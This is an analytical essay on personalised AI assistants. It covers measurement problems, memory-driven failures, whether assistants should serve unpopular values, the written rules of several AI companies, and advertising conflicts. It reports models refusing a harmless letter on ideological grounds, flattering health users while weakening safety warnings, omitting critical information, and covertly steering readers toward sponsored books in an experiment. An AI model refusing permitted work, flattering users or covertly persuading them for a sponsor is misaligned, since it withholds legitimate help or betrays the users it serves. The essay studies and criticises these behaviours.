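All these results combine many people. Testing the assistant on Ruth alone would take far more patience than she is likely to have. In the invented example, about 47 blind comparisons would probably be enough to show that she prefers personalised replies to generic ones. Distinguishing 70% from 62% is much harder. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of comparisons for each profile is

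n = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.08² ≈ 546

Ruth would have to judge more than a thousand pairs. By the time she had finished, her preferences might have changed.

Smaller tests can easily mislead researchers about who benefits. In Romanova and colleagues' data, a tenth of the users seemed to account for about half of the total effect. But the researchers calculated that almost the same concentration would appear if the underlying effect were identical for everyone. With about five articles per user, chance alone could explain most of the apparent benefit or harm to particular users.

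A test with one person can detect a large benefit or a serious failure, but it will usually miss small differences in fit. If a provider tells Ruth that her assistant suits her 8% better than a generic one, that figure is almost certainly an average across users.

### When a profile makes replies worse

Personalisation can lower the quality of a reply while making it look more attentive. In Hong and colleagues' test of seven assistants, only GPT-5.5 did better with a profile for all five types of user. It was also the only one that did not systematically shorten its replies when given a profile, and the assistants that shortened their replies the most also declined the most in quality. Profiles did especially badly on legal questions, and they did worse when the conversation had already given the assistant some idea of what the user wanted.

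Many failures start with a stored note about the user that has no bearing on the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a lively home full of guests and wants to buy Valentine's Day presents for a moody cat. A model that relies on the note about guests might plan a party for the cat. In *OP-Bench* (2026), memory systems retrieved notes even when they were completely irrelevant, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much weight as the question. Memory also made the models' language more flattering.

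Storing more notes does not necessarily help. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) reports that health assistants became less reliable as they accumulated similar notes, an effect it calls memory saturation.

Missing information is the most worrying failure, because the user is unlikely to notice it. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark in an ordinary conversation about, for example, tidying a garage or planning a dinner. Models then wrote notes for future use. Between 78% and 100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, so the models recorded a single remark as a lasting trait of the user.

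When the user later asked an important question, four of the five models left out information critical to the decision more often than with no earlier chat. The increase was 14 percentage points for a Gemini model and 5 to 7 points for the other three. However, the Gemini model also left out more after an earlier chat without the remark, and only DeepSeek showed a clear additional effect from the remark. Some of the increase may therefore come from carrying over any notes at all.

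Medicine shows how a reply can please its reader more while protecting them less. Omar, in *User memory teaches health consumer AI to wrap a no in agreement* (2026), tested six commercial models on 36 cases of misinformation about supplements and wellness products. Each model answered every case without any stored notes, and again with notes from a patient who favoured the supplement. When the notes were always in view, the replies changed as follows:

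| Feature of the reply | No notes | Notes favouring the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable language | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Direct endorsement or permission | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| Resistance on safety grounds | 41.2% | 36.7% |
| Reference to evidence | 42.1% | 36.1% |

The rise in endorsement was small enough to be due to chance. Every reply mentioned the specific risk, with or without the notes. So with the notes, the models mostly gave the same medical answer, but more warmly and with somewhat less resistance. A patient who already wants the supplement could easily take this as approval, and might well rate the reply more highly.

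The patients were simulated, so the experiment can't show whether any real patient would take a harmful product. Software scored the replies by looking for set phrases, and some of the added warmth came from repeating the patient's own words. Adjusting for this repetition cut the rise in agreeable language from 18.7 points to 5.7. The effect on tone was smaller when models could choose whether to open the notes. Three of the six models never opened them, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so 83% of the time.

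### Testing against considered values

A rating given straight after a reply can't show whether the assistant helped Ruth drink less, keep up her giving or pay her rent. Someone would have to follow her for months to find out. *JARVIS-Bench* covers several weeks of people's lives, but it tests how well models predict those people's preferences, not how an assistant affects their lives.

A long-term trial would assign people at random to a personalised assistant or a default one. Before it began, each person would record their considered values and name the results they care about. Ruth might choose the number of evenings she drinks, her donations and her rent payments. She should do this without the assistant's help, and again two weeks later, since Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers in that time.

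Poole and Jahanbakhsh have built part of such a test. They compare replies with a person's questionnaire scores because asking users whether a reply reflects their values also captures whatever else they like about it. But their AI rater's scores correlated only 0.48 with human ratings of the same values. A questionnaire about such broad values would also miss Ruth's resolution about weeknight wine.

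The trial would need enough occasions when Ruth's values conflict with each other or with a passing wish. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice that they sampled from real chat logs. Most requests of other kinds would show little difference between an assistant that serves Ruth's values and one that merely pleases her. To isolate the effect of fitting the assistant to Ruth, researchers could add short trials in which it uses the profile of a stranger similar to her. Doing this for months would be hard to justify, especially for medical or financial advice. Doctors or other specialists could check the replies for missing information.

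Ruth would then judge important decisions when she made them, again the next morning, and again at the end of the trial. Her final judgment isn't enough, because the assistant may have changed the standard she judges by. The group with the default assistant would show how much people's values shift anyway. If Ruth's group became more relaxed about drinking than the others, the researchers should report both how satisfied she was at the end and how far she had moved from her original goals. They would still need to decide which of the two measures how well the assistant served her.

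## Should an assistant adopt values that most people find wrong?

Few people would object to an assistant that helps Ruth drink less or keep tithing. But if every assistant serves its own user's values, some will serve values that others find mistaken, offensive or dangerous. Whether an assistant should adopt such values depends partly on what adopting them involves.

### Four ways to treat a value

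An assistant can do four different things with a user's value:

- Representing it means recording it accurately and predicting what the user would approve of.
- Respecting it means leaving the user free to hold it, without mockery, unrequested lectures or hidden attempts to change it.
- Acting on it means letting it shape what the assistant writes, buys or arranges.
- Sharing it means treating it as correct and promoting it, whether or not the user asks.

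People often understand someone else's values, or even act on them, without adopting them. An atheist caterer can learn the rules of a kosher kitchen, accept them as the client's choice and cook by them without believing in them. A police negotiator may understand a hostage-taker's values very well and act on none of them.

Suppose Ruth's church teaches that divorced people may not remarry while their former spouse is alive. Ruth is divorced and follows this rule, although most of her friends think it is cruel. She asks her assistant never to suggest dating and to help her turn down an invitation to a friend's second wedding.

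The other cases involve Colin, an invented neighbour who despises immigrants from one country. In the mildest version, he tells only his assistant. In a worse one, he asks it for twenty insulting posts about them for a local forum. In the worst, he asks it when a man from that country usually walks home alone, because he plans to attack him.

| Case | Represent | Respect | Act on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
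| Ruth's rule on remarriage | Yes | Yes | Yes, in her own life | No |
| Colin's private contempt | Yes | His freedom to hold it | Not where it affects others | No |
| Insulting posts | Yes | His freedom to write them himself | Disputed | No |
| Planned attack | Yes | No | No | No |

Representing a value is the easiest of the four to defend. Even in the attack example, an assistant must be able to represent Colin's aim to recognise his question as dangerous.

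An assistant that records a user's prejudice can also act on it without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose Colin has a spare room to let and asks his assistant to shortlist five applicants. A personal reward model, which predicts how highly he would rate each reply, may have learned that he prefers lists without anyone from a country whose people he despises. The assistant would then leave those applicants out, which would be illegal in many countries. Colin never asked for this, nothing in the conversation looks hateful, and the applicants never find out. His contempt stays private only if the assistant keeps it out of every task that affects other people.

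Ruth's rule can also affect other people. Turning down the wedding invitation may hurt her friend, but people are free to decline invitations, and the assistant can help her do it kindly. If she asked it to search her divorced daughter's messages for signs of a new boyfriend, she would be imposing the rule on someone who had never accepted it.

The assistant can respect Colin without agreeing with him. If he asks whether immigrants from that country commit most of the burglaries in town, the assistant should give him the real figures. Kirk and colleagues warn that language models already tend to mirror a user's assumptions, and that personalisation makes people more likely to hear their own biases confirmed.

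None of these cases requires the assistant to share the user's value. Sharing it is hardest to avoid in the kind of agent Gwern proposes, which imitates its user. A model trained to write what Colin would write will express contempt wherever Colin would, including in emails to possible tenants. The effect on the tenants is much the same whether the model shares his values or only predicts them.

### Equal respect, liberty and the lawyer's role

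One argument for adopting unpopular values is that people deserve equal respect. If an assistant helps secular users live by their values but hesitates over Ruth's, it treats her as a lesser customer. The provider can't avoid unequal treatment by keeping everyone on its defaults, because the defaults aren't neutral. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which more training on human feedback made a model express more polarised views on gun rights and immigration, and favour some religions over others.

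Unpopularity is also poor evidence that a value is wrong. Most white Americans in the 1950s disapproved of interracial marriage, so an assistant that served only popular values would have advised couples against it.

But the immigrants on Colin's street are owed equal respect too. The assistant can treat Colin as an equal by doing his tax return as carefully as anyone's, whereas writing the posts would mean taking his side against theirs. So the argument covers Ruth's rule but not the posts. It still gives providers a reason for caution, because somebody has to judge which views demean others. Ruth's friend may well feel that the rule on remarriage demeans her, and a provider that refused to help with anything anyone found demeaning would have to refuse Ruth too.

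A second argument appeals to liberty. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Kirk and colleagues suggest that Mill's principle could permit personalisation as long as it doesn't harm others. By this standard, an assistant could adopt Ruth's rule, because it harms no one else, but could not help with the attack.

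Mill also discussed a case similar to Colin's posts. He thought people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that society could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By that reasoning, the same insult might be tolerable on a forum that few people read, but dangerous in a street's group chat the night after a burglary.

However, Mill's principle restricts force, and declining to help someone is not force. Colin can still write the posts himself. His freedom to publish them doesn't oblige anyone else to help him, just as a printer doesn't have to accept every pamphlet.

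This reply is weaker if nearly everybody writes with an assistant and all the large providers refuse to help express the same views. Refusal would then work much like a ban, but there would be no law for people to vote on or challenge. That is a good reason for narrow refusals and several competing providers, but it hardly shows that each provider must write Colin's insults.

Kirk and colleagues also briefly sketch how other philosophers might set the limits. A Kantian could defend personalisation as part of a person's autonomy, as long as users act on principles that everyone could adopt and don't infringe anyone's dignity. This standard would exclude the posts even if they caused no further harm. Someone drawing on Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas could instead require personal choices to enhance the common good. Ruth's rule might fail that test in a town where few people share her faith,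 so the test is risky for anyone with unusual values.

The third argument is an analogy with lawyers. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's views. The rules also forbid lawyers to help with a crime, let them withdraw when a client insists on something they find repugnant, and allow them to break confidentiality to prevent a reasonably certain death or serious injury. An assistant that worked this way would help Ruth, handle Colin's ordinary business and refuse to help with the attack. It might also warn somebody. It could decline the posts, but would not have to.

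The comparison is less convincing outside a courtroom. A lawyer can argue one side because the other side usually has a lawyer too, and a judge decides between them. Zuckerberg relies on this balance when he argues, in Meta's August 2026 essay, that courts would be fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer. But there is no judge on Colin's forum, and the people he insults can't undo the insult with good assistants of their own. A lawyer also has dozens of clients rather than millions, owes them a legal duty of loyalty, and can lose their licence for misconduct.

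### Complicity and scale

People who knowingly help with a wrong usually share some of the blame for it. If the assistant writes Colin's posts, it composes every insult in them, so it contributes much more than a phone company does by carrying his calls. The company that designed the assistant to comply can bear blame whether or not an AI system can.

Taken too far, this objection would rule out helping anyone who sometimes behaves badly. An assistant that books Colin's dentist appointment is also helping a man who may post insults that evening. Complicity must therefore depend on how much and how directly the help contributes to the wrong, and whether the helper could tell. By these measures, the posts are a clear case of complicity. The shortlist is at least as bad, because the assistant itself picks the people to exclude. Correcting the spelling in a post that Colin wrote is closer to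 borderline.

The problem grows with the number of users. Twenty posts from one man may do little damage, but a provider that agrees to write them for Colin has in effect agreed to write them for everyone like him. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and one in a thousand asks for twenty insulting posts a week. The assistant would then write two million a week. Without its help, Colin might have written only three of his twenty. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone adapts a model to write misogynistic comments for social media and argue against women's rights on their behalf. They cite GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an online forum, as proof that people can produce extremely toxic language at scale.

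Wrongful refusals add up in the same way. Suppose the same users send 50 million harmless requests a week that mention race, religion or nationality. If the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of them, it refuses 500,000 requests a week from people such as historians quoting propaganda or immigrants writing about abuse they have received. A provider therefore has to weigh the harm refusals prevent against the help they withhold.

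A simple formula shows how this comparison depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of people sending a particular request who would use the answer to do harm. Let H be the extra harm each of them would do with the answer, and B the benefit to each of the others. Refusing everyone is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H)

If the harm is as large as the benefit, the provider should refuse only when more than half of the senders mean harm. If the harm is 999 times as large, the threshold falls to one sender in a thousand. The harm, H, includes only what the assistant's help adds, so it is small when people could easily get the same help elsewhere.

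Many people ask when the last bus reaches their road, and almost all of them want to get home, so an assistant should answer them. Colin has announced that he plans to attack someone, so p is close to 1 for his question and the harm is severe. With the insulting posts, nobody has to guess how the sender will use them. The harm of each post is fairly small but nearly certain, and it is hard to find a legitimate benefit.

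Personalisation complicates this calculation because a record of the user changes the estimate of p. If Colin has threatened his neighbour in earlier conversations, the assistant has reason to be suspicious when he asks about the bus. But if it becomes suspicious of everyone who admits to an ugly opinion, people will learn to hide their opinions, and it will have less information about the few who are dangerous. A sensible compromise is to treat threats as evidence of danger and give very little weight to opinions alone.

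### Preferences that should not count

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who judged social arrangements by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences added together. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he argued that people's own preferences determine what is good for them, once one corrects for mistakes of fact and reasoning. But he excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the total.

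An invented example shows why he needed the exclusion. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from seeing a man humiliated, and he would lose 500. Adding everything up gives

1,000 × 1 − 500 = +500

so the humiliation counts as an improvement. If malicious pleasure has no weight, the total is −500 and it counts as a loss. Harsanyi's justification was that people care about satisfying one another's preferences out of goodwill. Goodwill towards Colin is a reason to want him fed, housed and happy, but not a reason to help him hurt someone else. On this view, he remains a full member of the moral community while his malice has no say in it.

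One reply is that Harsanyi was explaining how to add up the preferences of a whole society, whereas Colin's assistant serves only Colin, much as his lawyer acts for him without first adding up everybody's preferences. But the provider is closer to Harsanyi's position, because it writes rules that apply to all its users and to the people they affect. The exclusion therefore makes more sense as a guide to the provider's rules than as a judgment for each assistant to make alone.

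A more damaging problem is that the exclusion depends on motives. Colin might want fewer immigrants in his town because he despises them, while another resident wants the same thing because the school is full. Their assistants would have to tell malice from concern about the school, and systems that infer what people want from their behaviour already make many mistakes. Motives can also be irrelevant. If Colin planned the attack purely to collect a debt, he might feel no malice, but his assistant would still have to refuse to help.

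Robert Goodin's essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986) argues for filtering preferences before they count towards a decision, whereas a system of rights blocks unacceptable results at the end. He argues partly that people already launder their own preferences. They have wishes they would rather not have, such as Ruth's wish for wine, and they often keep spiteful reasons to themselves when defending a position in public. Goodin also argues that we should respect preferences only out of respect for the people who hold them, and that this cannot justify respecting preferences that degrade other people.

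The obvious worry is who decides which values to filter out. A company that removed Colin's contempt could remove Ruth's rule in the same way, perhaps while telling itself that she would thank it later. Goodin's appeal to people's own second thoughts limits this somewhat, because Ruth endorses her rule on reflection. But Colin may endorse his contempt on reflection too, and then the only reason to filter it out is respect for other people.

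The two kinds of filter also correspond to different designs for an assistant. An assistant that filters its records would never store Colin's contempt, so it would have a false picture of him and might not notice that his choices of tenant follow a pattern. An assistant that filters its actions instead can keep an accurate record and still refuse to let it affect a shortlist. The second design seems better for people like Colin's applicants, although it requires more care with privacy.

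This leaves a fairly strong case for refusing to write the posts. Colin loses little, since he can write an insult in a minute, and the people he targets gain something real. But this case does not extend to everything he might write about immigration. If he wants to ask his MP to lower the number of visas, the assistant should help him write a good letter, even if contempt is part of his motive. Other people can answer an argument about visas, and many people make the same argument without contempt.

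### Three tiers of limits

Kirk and colleagues proposed a way to turn these judgements into rules in 2023 and developed it in 2024. National or international law would set restrictions that nobody can change, each provider would add its own, and users would decide the rest. Under their proposal, no tier may allow what a higher one forbids, so a user cannot waive the provider's rules and a provider cannot waive the law.

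Under one proposal, the law governs child abuse material and incitement to genocide. The provider sets the rules for behaviour that is legal but risky or controversial, and its reasons may include ethics, community norms, strategy and profit. One provider might let users give a model far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only more centrist positions. Users have complete freedom over matters such as reading level, style and what the assistant remembers.

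Under this scheme, Ruth's rule would normally be up to her, and the law would settle the attack. Colin's private contempt would be his own business unless the provider objected to a model that adapts to it. Who decides about the posts would depend on where he lives. Insulting a national group is generally legal in the United States, so the provider would decide there, but it can be a crime in Germany, where the law might settle the matter.

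The ranking works well only where the laws are decent. If a government banned Ruth's church, an assistant that put the law first would have to refuse to help her follow the church's teaching. Kirk and colleagues count international rights frameworks among the legal limits, which could help her, but a company operating in that country would still have to choose between those frameworks and the local law.

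Providers' rules also work differently from laws. Kirk and colleagues compare the rules to infrastructure regulation, which uses computer code to restrict what people can do. People can break an unjust law and challenge it in court afterwards. A user whose assistant refuses a request usually cannot challenge the refusal in court, though they may be able to switch to a different assistant.

### A chosen rule set above a fixed minimum

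In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets users choose from a library of rule sets called Creed Constitutions. These cover such things as a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law and material suitable for schoolchildren. Users also set how strictly the assistant should follow each one, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate).

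A separate program, the "superego", then checks each plan before the assistant carries it out. It can allow the plan, block it, change it or ask the user. This lets people distinguish what they dislike from what they will not do, a distinction that a weighted sum of preferences blurs. In one of the paper's examples, a person who dislikes aubergine might eat it at a group meal, while another person must never eat pork.

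The system suits Ruth because she could adopt a rule set written by her church, set the rule on remarriage to 5 and leave the advice on modest clothing at 2. Watson and colleagues also propose a marketplace where communities publish rule sets and others copy and adapt them, so she would not have to write her own.

Most of the rule sets they describe restrict the person who chooses them. Colin's values mainly concern what happens to other people, and a marketplace open to everyone would sooner or later contain a rule set written by people who agree with him. To protect against this, the system places a "universal ethical floor" beneath all the rule sets. No user can switch it off, and it blocks overtly harmful, unethical or illegal output. It should stop the attack, even if Colin breaks his plan into harmless-looking steps, because the superego can follow a task from one step to the next.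 It would probably stop the posts too.

But somebody has to decide what counts as unethical. The floor draws on the work of an initiative that includes some of the paper's authors. People who reject Ruth's rule might call it unethical too, and her settings can't protect her if the floor's designers agree with them.

Watson and colleagues tested the system on HarmBench and AgentHarm, two collections of harmful requests. It lowered harm scores by up to 98.3%, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it refused every request in AgentHarm's harmful set. This is good evidence that the floor can stop clearly harmful requests such as the attack. But the results are weak evidence of how the system handles unpopular but harmless values, because a system that refused every request would also get a perfect refusal score.

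### The companies' written rules

Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already enforce too many of their own values. In Meta's essay, he says an unnamed leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. If that account is accurate, the refusal was clearly a mistake by nearly any standard discussed here. Reasonable people disagree about testing, parents who dislike it can choose another school, and the letter insults nobody.

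The example supports Zuckerberg's view that an agent should follow its user's values rather than the company's, but the case is too clear-cut to show where the limits belong. He allows for "important legal and safety boundaries" without saying what they are. They would surely rule out the attack, and Ruth's rule is the sort of value he wants agents to serve. He leaves unclear whether the boundaries would also rule out insulting posts, which are often legal and not obviously unsafe.

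He also switches between two of the four ways to treat a value, first saying that agents should share a person's goals and values and later defining alignment as helping people achieve their goals. The later definition is safer, because an agent that shared Colin's contempt would express it unasked. As for who decides, Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, which puts a check on Zuckerberg but keeps the decision inside the company.

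OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a more detailed hierarchy, in which the company writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the previous year's version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI already aimed to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. OpenAI says a core reason for having the document is its belief in AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

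The October 2026 version adds a section on how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This helps Ruth, who would not have to explain her rule every time. The new version also makes following relevant social norms a default. Most people around Ruth reject her rule, so the default could work against her if a model misapplied it, though she should be able to override an ordinary default by asking.

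The provision most relevant to Colin is about points of view. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that the model should be objective by default, and that users may explicitly ask it to take a particular view, but that it should not adopt one because it guesses they would like it. An assistant that followed this would not start echoing Colin's contempt after reading his old messages, and the same principle should keep his contempt out of the shortlist.

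If Colin asks for the posts outright, other rules apply. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the February 2025 version's rules on hateful content about protected groups, abuse, violent extremism and illicit behaviour. Mowshowitz finds the October 2026 version similar to its predecessor in practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same chain of command, so the model should still refuse both the posts and the attack. The model is also not allowed to get round a prohibition by delegating the task to another system.

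Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the model with little guidance on hard cases. Two such cases would be a request for a harsh joke about Colin's own relatives, who come from that country, and a post that criticises a religious practice in bitter language. The document also describes only how OpenAI wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

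Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, absolutely prohibits a few actions, including helping with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Claude is meant to decide almost everything else by weighing benefits and harms. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action.

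Anthropic's list of absolute prohibitions does not include an attack on one man, but the judgement is easy. In the constitution's example, Claude should help someone who asks how to whittle a knife, but not someone who wants to whittle a knife to kill their sister. Under the constitution, Claude should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the group, which is close to the calculation with p, H and B above. Claude should help Ruth, and it should help Colin with everything ordinary. It would probably decline the posts, though a different model with the same instructions might draw the line elsewhere. Judgement can handle the bitter post about a religious practice better than a fixed rule can, but it makes the answer harder for users to predict.

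Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under this priority, Colin's agent would have to stop if it met an obstacle while gathering information for the attack. But the priority alone does not determine which of a user's values a model may serve.

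In the table, a dash marks a case that the principles described above do not settle.

| Source of limits | Ruth's rule | Private contempt | Insulting posts | Planned attack | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers | Help | Up to Colin, unless the provider objects | Depends on country and provider | Refuse | Lawmakers, then the provider, then the user |
| Chosen rule sets | Help, as strictly as she likes | — | Probably refuse | Refuse | The user, above a minimum set by the designers |
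| Meta's definition | Help | Probably leave alone | — | Refuse | The user, within limits set by law and Meta |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Help | Don't adopt it by guessing | Refuse | Refuse | OpenAI, then developers, then users |
| Anthropic's constitution | Help | Help with ordinary tasks | Probably refuse | Refuse | Anthropic, through Claude's judgement |
| Microsoft's draft | — | — | — | Stop when a rule forbids it | Microsoft |

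The immigrants Colin wants to insult have almost no part in these decisions. Those who can vote can influence the law, but many immigrants can't vote. OpenAI is asking the public for comments on its new Model Spec, as 林 reports, but the company chooses which comments to accept.

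## Whose interests does a personal assistant serve?

The companies that write these rules also earn money from the assistants that follow them, some of it from businesses that want to sell things to users. An assistant can follow every written rule, know exactly what Ruth likes, and still recommend whatever pays its provider the most.

### One assistant, two clients

A personal assistant often adds a third party to the principal-agent problem that Gwern describes. Ruth wants good advice, the provider wants revenue, and a restaurant, shop or bank may pay the provider to send it customers. The provider then has two clients, and the business can check the provider's work much better than Ruth can. A restaurant can count its bookings, while Ruth sees the restaurant that the assistant picked but not the ones it passed over.

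Suppose she asks for somewhere to eat on Friday, and two Thai restaurants nearby serve good alcohol-free drinks. With invented numbers, the first suits her slightly better, at 9.0 out of 10 against 8.8, but the second pays the provider £4 per booking. An assistant that considers both might rank them by

score = f + w × m

where f is how well the restaurant suits the user, m is the payment in pounds, and w is the weight that the system gives to each pound. If w is 0.1, the first restaurant scores 9.0 and the second scores 8.8 + 0.4 = 9.2. The assistant recommends the second, in the short, blunt style Ruth likes. She has a pleasant evening, stays sober and gives the reply full marks. She has lost 0.2 points, which she will never notice, and the provider can earn its £4 again on millions of similar bookings.

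A more accurate profile doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because the provider can use it to see where Ruth is nearly indifferent and how much extra she would pay without complaint. The usual tests would also miss the problem, since either restaurant would beat a generic suggestion.

The provider may also have something of its own to sell. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI shopping service, Daydream, that takes a 20% commission, and suggests that Amazon may have to show that its shopping assistant, Rufus, does not favour Amazon's own goods. Amazon expected Rufus to bring in $10 billion in extra sales in one year.

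The company that provides Ruth's assistant can also make money from the time she spends with it. After a humiliating day at work, she might be best served by a short reply suggesting that she phone a friend, but a soothing reply that ends with a question keeps her talking. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) distinguishes between the measures a company might train its assistant on. Measures of whether users benefit create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the company knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't fix them because doing so would reduce use. Measures of retention or revenue create a direct conflict.

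### Choosing a book with a paid adviser

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far an assistant can shift what people choose. In two experiments, 2,012 e-book readers in the United States each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, believing they would receive it. About 400 used an ordinary search page. The rest chatted with an assistant built on one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

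The software randomly marked a fifth of the products as sponsored. The search page put them at the top of each list of ten. In the chats, the model received the five books that best matched the reader's request, one of them sponsored. There were four versions of the chat:

- With placement only, the sponsored book came first, but the model described every book neutrally.
- With persuasion, the researchers told the model to talk readers into choosing the sponsored book.
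- With disclosed persuasion, they also warned readers beforehand and labelled the book "Sponsored".
- With hidden persuasion, they told the model to persuade readers without letting them notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books | Change in keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
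| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, disclosed persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The third column shows, on average, what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. People who noticed no steering count as zero.

Readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and placing sponsored books at the top of the search page changed that rate very little. Moving from search to chat made no clear difference either. But instructing the model to persuade nearly tripled the rate compared with search, and the five models were about equally persuasive. Only 22.3% of readers in the persuasion group noticed any steering, and 14.6% noticed it when the model hid its intent.

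The models rarely lied. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and were much more likely to add caveats about the others. These caveats and flat descriptions of the other books predicted that readers would choose the sponsored book better than any kind of praise did. The only praise that clearly predicted this choice was a pitch tailored to the reader, which is worrying for personal assistants. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these results are correlations.

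The rate was 5.7 points lower with disclosure, but this could be due to chance, since with groups of this size the true reduction could plausibly be anything from zero to about 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart. Labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the readers who had a warning and a label still took the sponsored book.

Afterwards, readers could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between groups, which Salvi and colleagues took as a sign that the persuaded readers were genuinely convinced. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so which book they got can't have mattered much to them. People are probably easiest to steer when they are nearly indifferent, as they could easily be among five books that all match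 their request.

The experiment therefore shows how an assistant can satisfy its user and serve a sponsor at the same time, but not whether it could do so when the user is choosing a mortgage. It could also understate the problem, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would target the readers most likely to want its product.

### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

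OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. CTech's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads hit $1 billion* reports that the ad business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) limits ads to adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans. The system matches ads to the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, but keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Ads are labeled and kept separate from the answer, and OpenAI says they do not influence it. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model works out what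 the user wants over several messages and runs the auction for the ad space.

Under these rules, ChatGPT's ads resemble the placement-only chat, where sponsorship had a small effect. The promise to keep payments out of the answer is therefore the most important one, and users cannot check it. OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*, September). Users should know whose agent they are talking to, but disclosed persuasion, the closest match in the experiment, still worked on more than half of the readers.

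*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is also bringing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and adding sponsored results to follow-up questions in the United States. *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (Slashdot, 2026) explains that information from a user's Gmail, Photos and Drive can now shape those ads, but only if the user connects these services.

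Google's separate Gemini assistant may also get ads. In December 2025 the company had no plans for ads there, but a year later it was hiring a director to build them. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) says the listing describes models that piece together clues from several messages to tell when someone might want to buy something. The listing also requires paid content to be clearly distinguishable. By contrast, Anthropic advertised its refusal to run ads in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

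### What a duty of loyalty forbids

The law already has rules for people who manage other people's affairs. Trustees and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means they owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve. They must put those people's interests ahead of their own and any third party's, and avoid conflicts of interest.

The duty is strict. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment does well, because her client was entitled to a judgement free of that interest. By this standard, the provider wrongs Ruth as soon as the £4 influences its recommendation, even if the second restaurant is better. The duty doesn't forbid profit as such, so the provider could still charge Ruth a fee.

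Loyalty therefore requires more than helpfulness. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that work on aligning AI with people's values has neglected conflicts between users and the companies that deploy agents for them. It proposes training agents to be loyal to their users except where loyalty would break the law, so a loyal agent would still refuse to help Colin plan his attack. Lange thinks correcting the assistant's behaviour is not enough, because a company that still profits from engagement will face the same conflict of interest in its next decision about the assistant.

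Doctors and lawyers learn sensitive things about their clients, and their fiduciary duty forbids them to use that information against those clients. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect people's data and invite their trust should count as "information fiduciaries", with similar though lighter duties. Fiduciary duty does not currently cover conversational AI, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026).

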